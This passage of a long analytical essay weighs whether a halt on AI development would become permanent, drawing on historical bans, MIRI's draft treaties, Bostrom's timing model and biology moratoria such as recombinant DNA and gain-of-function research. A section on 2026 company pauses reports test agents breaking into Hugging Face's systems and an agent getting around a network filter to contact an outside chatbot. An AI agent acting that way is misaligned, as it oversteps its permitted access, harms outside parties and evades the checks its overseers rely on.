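Barnett thinks ordinary regulation could hold back AI for about fifty years, but that a thousand-year pause would need something more drastic. Heninger doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary rules. In his model, the founders of a lasting institution must build something that survives for a generation, then convince the next generation that it is worth keeping. If they fail, their power does not help, because even the elite will stop maintaining a system it no longer believes in. He calls this his oversimplified model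 of what happened to the Soviet Union.

The Jewish and Muslim prohibitions on pork fit this account. Believers have kept them for well over a thousand years, often without police enforcement, and progress in other fields did not suffer. But these rules bind only people who accept them, while a worldwide ban on a technology must also stop people who don't accept it.

Persuasion also has to succeed many times in a row. If a generation takes 25 years, an institution needs forty successful handovers to last a thousand years. With a 90% chance of success at each handover, it has a 66% chance of lasting a century but only a 1.5% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need about a 98% chance of success at each handover.

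If Heninger is right about persuasion, however, the most durable ban is one that people learn as children to regard as obviously right, and such a ban is also the most likely to remain after the reason for it is gone. He expects people to keep believing in a ban on one technology while they welcome others, but his model does not guarantee that their suspicion would be limited to the banned technology.

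### The view that bans wear away

Other people doubt that bans lead to stagnation because they doubt that bans last. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Futility of Prohibition* that bans are "in effect postponements". He looked for every official prohibition of a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group in the past thousand years, and found about forty. By his count, some early bans lasted a century or more, including China's ban on ships for ocean exploration (three centuries), a ban on silk reeling in Italy (two) and Japan's ban on guns (one). Later bans were shorter, which he attributes to faster technological change.

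Part of this shortening may arise because his chart includes only bans that have ended. Suppose every ban has a 1% chance of ending each year. Nearly all the bans that began 500 years ago will have ended, after about 97 years on average. Only 39% of those that began 50 years ago will have ended, after about 23 years on average, and the rest will be missing from the chart because they are still in force. Recent bans would then seem to last about a quarter as long as old ones, even though the yearly chance of ending was the same for both.

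Kelly's claim that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another is better supported. For example, Heninger estimates that China's ban on exploration ships in the early 1400s delayed colonialism worldwide by only about fifty years, although the effects on China may have lasted for centuries.

The broadest claim of this kind is the technological completion conjecture, from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the conjecture defines it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts continue. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular machines, so a permanent ban on nuclear reactors would be compatible with it if solar panels could provide the same cheap electricity.

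If the conjecture is true, someone will eventually restart forbidden work on an important capability unless progress stops altogether. General stagnation would then be a requirement for a permanent ban, not just a possible result of one. This does not contradict Heninger, who is mainly thinking of a century or so. The conjecture has no deadline, so even a five-hundred-year ban would not refute it, and we can infer little from it about what a fifty-year pause would do.

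Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false, for example if people never developed some technology they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent ban confined to one field would have this result. The conjecture therefore assumes that such bans eventually fail and gives no independent evidence that they do.

In 2002 Bostrom made the more practical claim that preventing a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible. Nielsen finds this too dismissive of bans. House locks do not stop a determined burglar, he says, but they are still worth having. He suggests that opposition to nuclear power has created a de facto ban on some kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop. Someone could object that these reactors therefore had no large commercial potential, but Nielsen answers that commercial potential is not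 fixed, because public feeling can change it. He is right, and treating a successful ban as proof that the technology had no such potential makes Bostrom's claim impossible to test.

### Technologies left unbuilt

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, four times as many as Kelly found, largely because he defines restraint more broadly. Kelly counted official prohibitions, while Maas also includes delays, projects abandoned after development, and decisions not to begin. One actor may have chosen the restraint alone, several may have agreed to it, or outsiders may have imposed it. Maas warns that many cases need further research and that his ratings of the strength of restraint are subjective.

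He described some of them in a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, an academic forum on law. Not all of them involved a deliberate choice. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

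Other cases were deliberate. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a network like the internet. None of these decisions stopped progress in general. OGAS might have helped many Soviet industries, but other countries built computer networks anyway.

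Maas thinks any such list is probably too short. People remember the terrible weapons that governments built, but projects that officials dropped at the planning stage get little attention, if anyone recorded them at all. Later observers also tend to misread why a state gave up a promising weapon, often assuming that it would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas accepts that this is sometimes correct, but says in a few cases concerns about risk, treaties or public pressure seem to have been decisive.

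Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count a technical failure as restraint. Project Excalibur was an American plan to destroy dozens of Soviet missiles as they launched. Maas lists it among weapons that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments, but Heninger says it turned out to be infeasible. Maas also suggests that early electric cars declined partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. One reader found this very hard to believe and blamed weak batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold just between 1990 and 2020. Another replied that the explanations overlap, because electric cars seemed feminine partly due to their shorter journeys. Because the causes are so uncertain, the 160 cases are better treated as leads to investigate than as a count of successful restraint.

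Maas thinks the record should make people slightly more optimistic that restraint is possible, but he does not claim that it would be easy or wise for AI. Restraint was more likely in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and earned no money during that time, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these features absent or weaker in AI.

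### How AI Impacts chose its cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition, covering cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that cancels a product to avoid bankruptcy would not qualify. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier writing, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it.

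By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contained three cases that Heninger had investigated and a longer list that nobody had yet examined. The three include geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate (for example, by reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), and challenge trials, in which researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers.

| Technology | Earliest date given | Estimated value forgone |
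|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | 1974 | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | 1964 | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | 1974 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the covid pandemic |

These amounts do not measure how tempted anyone was. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls this the biggest reason to doubt the cases. Earlier covid vaccines would have greatly benefited society but might not have earned Pfizer and Moderna much more, so the companies had less reason to push for challenge trials. Korzekwa cannot tell whether the real temptation across these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

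The restraint was also less complete than the table suggests. Heninger says opponents prevented even research into geoengineering. Opponents did block experiments, but Korzekwa reports that papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years after the taboo weakened in 2006. Ethical concerns made challenge trials rare, but researchers still carried out at least sixty between 1970 and 2018.

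Because AI Impacts looked for successful restraint, its collection can show that people sometimes give up large benefits to avoid harming others, but not how often attempts at restraint succeed. One reader complained that Heninger had left out the failures, and suggested that bans fail when people can make the forbidden thing secretly and with few resources. National prohibition of alcohol in the United States, which lasted only from 1920 to 1933, is an obvious example.

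The collection also cannot show how long restraint usually lasts, since all three investigated cases were still in progress. Kelly has the reverse problem, because he charted only bans that were over. In a hypothetical set of ten bans, six ended after an average of twenty years and four are still in force after fifty. The six that ended give an annual lifting rate of 5% (six endings in 120 years), while the four survivors give a rate of zero. All ten together give six endings in 320 years, or about 1.9% a year. At that rate a ban has nearly a 40% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 8% at the 5% rate.

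### The limits of fifty years

Heninger acknowledges that most of his evidence concerns halts of about fifty years. He considers it useful for judging a hundred-year halt, but accepts that there is much less evidence about a thousand-year one. One reader added that cheaper surveillance may soon let governments enforce bans far more strictly, in which case his evidence could be misleading even for a hundred-year halt.

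Several of Heninger's examples are weak. As he notes, the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against them. He lists atomic gardening, the use of radiation to cause mutations in plants, as a technology that was proposed but not developed. A reader replied that most Texas grapefruit and most California rice come from varieties bred this way, and that the method never dominated farming because nearly all mutations are useless. Heninger also observes that nobody has cloned the most effective soldiers, but an army that wanted to would have had no proven method and would have had to wait about twenty years for the clones to grow up. His remaining examples are good evidence that one field can stall while others advance, but they are not enough to estimate how likely this is for AI.

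Some readers objected to his calm about a fifty-year halt, even if he is right about how it would affect society. One wrote that most of the people they loved would die of old age in that time, and that this might be almost as bad as human extinction, though they were not sure. At the current rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 3.1 billion people would die in fifty years. Only the deaths that AI would have prevented would result from a halt, and nobody knows how many that is. Those deaths also have to be weighed against the deaths that unsafe AI might have caused.

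Heninger gives most weight to later generations. If their lives are likely to be good and to keep improving, he thinks stopping AI might be worth it for their sake. That does not help people who would die during the halt, and more historical cases would not settle how much weight to give them. Another reader was suspicious of the alarm about a future without AI because it is so recent. This reader pointed out that five years earlier, the people now alarmed had mostly expected to wait decades for advanced AI and had not described the wait as a catastrophe.

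## The case for long restraint with a planned end

Many of the people who want the longest halt to AI development still think humanity should build very advanced AI one day, and they would wait decades or longer if that made it safe. They can accept much of the evidence that restrictions linger and still favour a halt, if the danger is large enough and somebody has planned how the halt will end.

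### A mistake that can be undone

Supporters of long restraint argue mainly that a halt, unlike extinction, can be reversed. If governments stop AI development for thirty years and then find that the danger was small, they can resume it, having lost thirty years of benefits. If they go ahead and the danger proves real, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Writing about nature conservation in 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher similarly argued that keeping an option open has a value of its own when the alternative is irreversible and better information will arrive later.

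In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, use this reasoning to argue for a long halt. Nobody knows how hard it will be to solve the alignment problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The researchers think a five-year pause might reduce the risk a good deal but might also be too short. They therefore want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades, which leaders could still end early if they later judged a shorter one acceptable. They would also use the time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power, problems they expect to take years to address even if alignment proves easy.

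The argument has two gaps. People who die during a halt do not come back when it ends, so some of the harm is as irreversible as extinction. A halt is also reversible only if someone later has both the power and the will to end it, and people who fear a ratchet doubt that anyone will. How much these gaps matter depends on how likely the halt is to become permanent and how much danger it removes.

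### How much risk of permanence to accept

The trade-off fits in one line of algebra. Let success with advanced AI be worth 1, extinction 0, and permanent stagnation *s*. Going ahead now leads to catastrophe with probability *p*₀, so it is worth 1 − *p*₀. A pause would cut that probability to *p*₁ but has a chance *q* of never ending, so it is worth *qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*₁). The pause is better if

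*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *q*(1 − *p*₁ − *s*).

The left side is the risk of catastrophe that the pause removes, and the right side is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, multiplied by what humanity would then lose. If a pause cuts the risk from 20% to 10% and stagnation is worth 0.1, then *q* must be below 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. The table gives the highest acceptable *q* for other values of stagnation and for smaller and larger reductions in risk.

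| Value of permanent stagnation (*s*) | Risk falls from 20% to 10% | Risk falls from 20% to 18% | Risk falls from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 2.4% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 2.8% | anything below 100% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 3.8% | anything below 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6.3% | anything below 100% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 17% | anything below 100% |
| 0.8 | anything below 100% | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |

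The value of stagnation makes little difference until it approaches the value of going ahead at once, which is 0.8 in the first two cases. How far the pause reduces the risk matters much more. A pause that only lowers the risk from 20% to 18% is worse than going ahead at once if it has even a 5% chance of becoming permanent, unless stagnation would be nearly half as good as success.

But the fear that a halt would become permanent has almost no force for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90%. MIRI takes roughly this position. Its *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Two people can agree about how rules persist after the reasons for them are gone and still disagree about a halt, because one thinks the danger is 20% and the other thinks it is 90%.

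People also disagree about *s*. Anyone who thinks most of what matters lies in a far more advanced future will put it near zero, as Bostrom seems to when he classifies permanent stagnation as an existential risk. A selfish person alive today might do the same. Bostrom assumes in his 2026 paper that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which would make *s* about 0.03 if only length of life counted. Someone who thinks many generations of ordinary, peaceful human life would be nearly as good as anything AI could bring would give *s* a high value.

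The formula leaves out the value lost to a pause that does end. If the delay itself reduced the value of success by 5%, the limit of 12.5% would fall to about 7%. The formula also treats *q* as known. Matthew Barnett's estimate of 10–50% can't be used for *q*, because it covers long delays that could still end.

### How the proposed halts would end

The best-known call for a long halt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban. They published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website, but present it as an illustration because they are not policymakers or experts in international law. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a longer draft with almost the same clauses on duration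 and withdrawal.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had already proposed a broader idea, that once humanity has made itself safe from extinction, it should enter a "long reflection" to consider what kind of future it wants before taking any irreversible step.

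| Proposal | Length | Test for ending it | Who decides | Sunset or withdrawal clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty | Unlimited | None in the article on duration | Member states, under general treaty law | No sunset; 12 months' notice to withdraw |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Unlimited; they expect possibly decades | Several suggested in the report, none in the article on duration | An Executive Council, by consensus | No sunset; 12 months' notice to withdraw; review every three years |
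| Statement on Superintelligence | Not given | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody named | None |
| Ord's long reflection | Centuries or more | Enough confidence in the direction to take irrevocable steps | Humanity at large | None |

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts should agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse should be in place, and development should resume in one cautious project that the whole world can monitor. They leave the details open, and political leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the balance of power.

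None of these conditions appears in the draft's article on duration. A government that thought researchers had met them all would still have to persuade the Executive Council to end the halt. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and because amendments need consensus, either country alone could keep the halt in force. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules, but the need for consensus also makes the rules harder to remove each time the Council grows. If each member had an independent 50% chance of favouring an end in a given year, two members would both favour it in 25% of years, and five would all favour it in about 3%. Real governments influence one another, so these figures exaggerate the effect. A technical body could also make some changes in small steps by adjusting definitions and methods, subject to the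 Council's veto.

The right to withdraw would not let a country resume AI development. Under *Article XV* of Yudkowsky and Soares's draft, a country that leaves must first hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still act against it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues copy these duties, which they say go beyond any they could find in earlier treaties. They justify them on the grounds that one country leaving to race ahead might lead the others to follow. The clause makes an early collapse less likely, but it also prevents a single dissatisfied country from withdrawing to end a halt that had lost its purpose.

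Many ordinary treaties contain the phrase "unlimited duration," so it is less alarming than it sounds. Scher and colleagues mention the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, which governments replaced in 1994 when they created the World Trade Organization. Members could rewrite that agreement because they all wanted trade to continue in some form. But a ban on AI would last as long as even one powerful member preferred it to any replacement.

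Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. Bostrom notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses who could guide the world through the transition. If so, ending the halt they propose depends on progress in genetics and neuroscience, and general stagnation would ruin their plan too.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) recommend that governments first build the means to stop AI development, which they call an "Off Switch", and use it when they have the political will. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who warned of an indefinite pause.) The halt would last until the field had "justified confidence" that it could resume safely. Although they support a long halt, they concede that it is an incomplete strategy and do not consider it free of the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a stable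 worldwide dictatorship. They rate this risk for four possible futures. In their judgement, it is medium under a halt, the same as under today's light regulation, and high under an American race for dominance.

Ord's proposal differs from the others because it does not single out AI. He guessed that it might be worthwhile to spend centuries on the reflection. Life and progress in most areas would carry on during that time, and people would hold back only from steps that commit humanity to one future. Hanson objected in 2021 that small local changes often add up within a few decades to something too hard to reverse. Preventing that for centuries would take something like a world government. His objection is strong if the reflection must prevent all irreversible change, but weaker if it rules out only a few very large steps. In that case, people would have to agree on which steps those are.

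### Tests that nobody may pass

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Its website has recorded more than 71,000 signatures. One objection is that neither condition may ever be met, and that the public might not strongly support the project even after scientists agreed it would be safe and controllable.

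Much depends on how many researchers must agree for a consensus to count as broad. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. If the test were that 60% of researchers put this risk below 10%, the field would have passed in 2023, but the people who signed the statement would be unlikely to accept that as proof of safety. If the test required 90% of researchers, the field would have failed by a wide margin, and a determined minority could make it fail for decades.

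Supporters can reply that the ban should stay if scientists cannot agree that superintelligence is safe, which is the purpose of the test. This reply is persuasive if the disagreement reflects real danger, but less so if the remaining doubters would object to any system whatever the evidence, because their objections would then be weak evidence of danger.

A better reply is to rely on demonstrated results rather than opinion, using a record of solved alignment problems that outsiders can check, as Scher and colleagues suggest. This also answers part of Hanson's complaint that a ban would stop the research needed to lift it. Under their draft, people could keep using existing AI systems and could train new ones with up to 10²⁴ calculations, provided that inspectors approved and monitored any training above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four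 times the upper limit, so researchers would have fairly capable systems to practise on. Nobody knows whether what they learned would apply to far more capable systems, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only at capability levels where a failure would be fatal.

Public support is easier to measure but just as hard to plan for. Zvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that the organisers' own polling found 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Opinion would probably have to change a lot before politicians could claim strong public support for building superintelligence. A prohibition might delay that change by making the technology seem shameful, as Bostrom fears, or speed it up if safe and useful AI tools spread in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute says in its press release,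 *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that such tools could help solve pressing problems.

A halt might also end before anyone passes the test. Scher and colleagues imagine leaders who suspect that a secret project is close to superintelligence and must choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build the technology themselves. If they abandoned it, the halt would be temporary, but it would have ended for a very bad reason, the fear that a rival would build superintelligence first.

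### A date or a condition

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research intended to create artificial consciousness or known to risk creating it. He feared that people might create huge numbers of systems able to suffer before they understood what they were doing. He did not claim that the problem would be solved by 2050. Researchers would refine the ban as they learned more, and governments might repeal it earlier or extend it, so the date would work mainly as a deadline for deciding whether to keep the ban.

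The advantage of an end date is that a rule with a sunset clause expires if governments cannot agree, while a treaty of unlimited duration continues. Suppose a treaty lapses every ten years unless its members renew it, and each renewal has an 80% chance of passing. The treaty then has a 13% chance of lasting a century. A treaty without a sunset clause that has a 1% chance of ending each year has a 37% chance of lasting that long. But the first treaty also has a 20% chance of lapsing after only ten years, whether or not anyone has made AI safe by then.

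Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends limits that hold for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify when development can safely go ahead. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Negotiators would not have to write a technical test before they know enough, and the fixed date would prevent the organisation from putting off the question for ever. However, the organisation could still set conditions that nobody can meet. Its staff might have their own reasons to be strict, since the organisation exists because of the limits.

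In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a regulator that promises to limit both danger and delay. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at almost everything. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and doing safety research. The regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe in any month below a ceiling. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake.

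Gan's figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Without safety research, the last system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company does nothing else, or about 17 months altogether. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take longer than 30 months, and no rule could keep the danger under the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

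Gan also finds a plan that works if the productivity is at least 69% of what he assumes. The company spends the first year only on safety and then follows its original path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company needs an eighth of its capacity for this research instead of half, and it can use the rest for more safety work. At 69%, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. He does not know whether any plan works between 57% and 69%.

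A limit on danger delays development for longer when safety research is less productive. In Gan's scenario, the limit causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieved nothing, no delay would be long enough. A halt that ends only when a condition is met can therefore become permanent even if every official is honest and wants it to end. A fixed schedule avoids this, but the danger can then vary and the schedule itself may increase it. When safety research is useless, one of the schedules he tests raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the company spends longer running dangerous systems.

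The numbers are illustrative and assume a catastrophe risk that many experts would call too high. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5–10%, though in answer to a different question. He also assumes that the company obeys, that assessors can measure the monthly danger, and that a rival affects the outcome only through the deadline. The relation between research productivity and the length of a halt does not depend on the exact figures, but nobody has measured that productivity.

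### How long a pause should last

If we can choose when a pause ends, there should be a best time to end it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom looks for that time, considering only the interests of people alive now. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. If people can expect to live 40 more years without it and 1,400 more if they survive its launch, launching gives them longer lives on average as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

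He then allows safety to improve over time. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The initial risk of catastrophe is *p*₀, and safety work removes the same fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. The length of life that people can expect is greatest if the launch takes place after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years, where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

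If the formula gives a negative number, the best course is to launch immediately. It produces these delays in years:

| Initial risk of catastrophe | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 18 | 14 | 9.4 | 4.6 |

Most of the delays are below ten years, because a long wait is unnecessary when safety work progresses very fast and often not worthwhile when it progresses very slowly. In the model, the best time to end the delay can also come while the risk is still high. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that time comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at first. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by nearly two percentage points, but one person in forty would die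 during that year, which cancels out the benefit.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a company has built a system that can do general human-level work, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He therefore recommends pausing at that point, usually for months or a few years. In more realistic versions of his model, valuing later years of life less tends to lengthen the best delay, unless life after the launch would also be much better. The old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, waiting fifty years could make sense, since most people would live to see the end of the wait.

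The disagreement with MIRI is partly about how high the initial risk is and how fast it falls. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's own formula is 21 years, and if it falls by only 1% a year, 31 years. The disagreement is also about whether to count future generations. Bostrom wrote in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that a utilitarian who counts them should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He deliberately leaves them out of the 2026 paper, so the paper cannot show that a long halt would be wrong for someone who cares about them.

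The formula also assumes that a pause ends as planned. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the pause becomes permanent, in which case people live out lives of ordinary length. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay drops from 9.4 years to 6.9. A small chance of permanence is thus a reason to shorten a pause, though in this example not a reason to avoid one.

### The company pauses of 2026

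AI companies briefly paused some of their work in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra*, which it published in September, it also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

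OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. This time it paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. The company set no date for this and decides for itself when it has met the condition. It does not seem to have announced a restart by early October.

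Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a longer period of restraint in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan summarises it, he thinks slower progress could give alignment research and testing another year or two. He wants companies and governments to coordinate the pace of development, which would not require stopping it.

The August pause shows that a company can stop part of its work and start again within weeks, but it is poor evidence about a treaty. OpenAI's customers and investors were waiting and its competitors were still working, so it had strong reasons to resume, and it needed nobody's permission. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, competitors would have stopped too, and the United States could not resume without China's consent.

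## How moratoria on biological research and gene technology ended or lasted

Biologists and governments have been halting lines of biological research since 1974, and those halts are the closest thing to a test of whether temporary limits become permanent. Matthew Barnett relies largely on them when he divides moratoria into those lifted quickly and those that last indefinitely. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists three of them as quickly lifted: the moratorium on recombinant DNA, an American pause, begun in 2014, on some virus research, and a partial halt that the FDA imposed on genetic screening in 2013. It lists the bans on cloning and on heritable changes to human genes as indefinite. But the American government halted the virus research again in 2025, and other halts fit neither class because lawmakers keep renewing them for a few years at a time.

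### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that they might accidentally create a new disease, since the bacterium most of them used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. On 26 July 1974 a panel led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments. *Trust in Science* describes these as experiments that added new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to self-copying DNA, and experiments that joined such DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force and many scientists protested, but they all observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

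The panel set no end date, but it proposed a way to end the halt. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to write safety rules, and it called for an international conference. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work could resume under strict precautions. This ended the general halt after seven months. NIH turned the conference's principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment for experiments of increasing risk.

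Scientists ended the halt because they had agreed on precautions. Evidence that the experiments were safe came later. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how NIH then relaxed the rules. By 1978 NIH had found the guidelines needlessly strict, but the first version contained no procedure for changing them, so any proposed revision could look like an attempt to break the rules. A new version in December 1978 added a procedure. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. Two scientists proposed making all the guidelines voluntary. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, and NIH adopted it in April 1982.

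Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, had the power to relax the rules because he had fought to keep it. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that he insisted on guidelines because he could revise them more easily than a law. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979. Some would have required licences, and at least one would have stopped all the research until somebody had assessed the risk. Congress was divided and passed none of them. Under a strict law, Fredrickson might have needed Congress's consent for changes he was able to make after a committee meeting.

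The scientists who had halted the technology were at first the people who most wanted it. In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), they acknowledged that the methods had no practical application yet, but they expected important ones. Commercial demand soon followed. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of gene cloning, cofounded Genentech in 1976. The Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms in 1980, and human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982. The halt and the early rules together probably delayed the field by no more than two or three years.

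The guidelines are still in force after fifty years. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biological hazards, which would also remove paperwork for low-risk research. According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published with the draft, the new policy would cover microbes that cause human disease, toxins and prions, even when no genetic modification is involved. This partly fits the ratchet view, since the rules may soon cover more kinds of research than they did in 1976. But most experiments with recombinant DNA have become far easier to do since then.

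### Virus research, halted twice

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might become more dangerous. By 2012, two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

The American government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014, stopping new funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause would last until a formal review had produced a new policy, so officials could end it without having to prove that the research was safe.

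The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the steps that ended it. A government advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and finished its recommendations in June 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. On 19 December 2017 the health department published a framework for reviewing proposals, and NIH ended the pause the same day (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

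One of the framework's eight criteria was that no safer method could answer the research question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought researchers could satisfy this criterion too easily by asking a question so narrow that only a dangerous experiment could answer it. The virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two bird flu studies, was among the scientists ready to propose new experiments. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended.

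The funding remained available for a little over seven years. In that time the covid pandemic led many people to suspect a laboratory accident, and the government wrote a stricter policy that was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told his science office to replace the new policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In September the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a replacement. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

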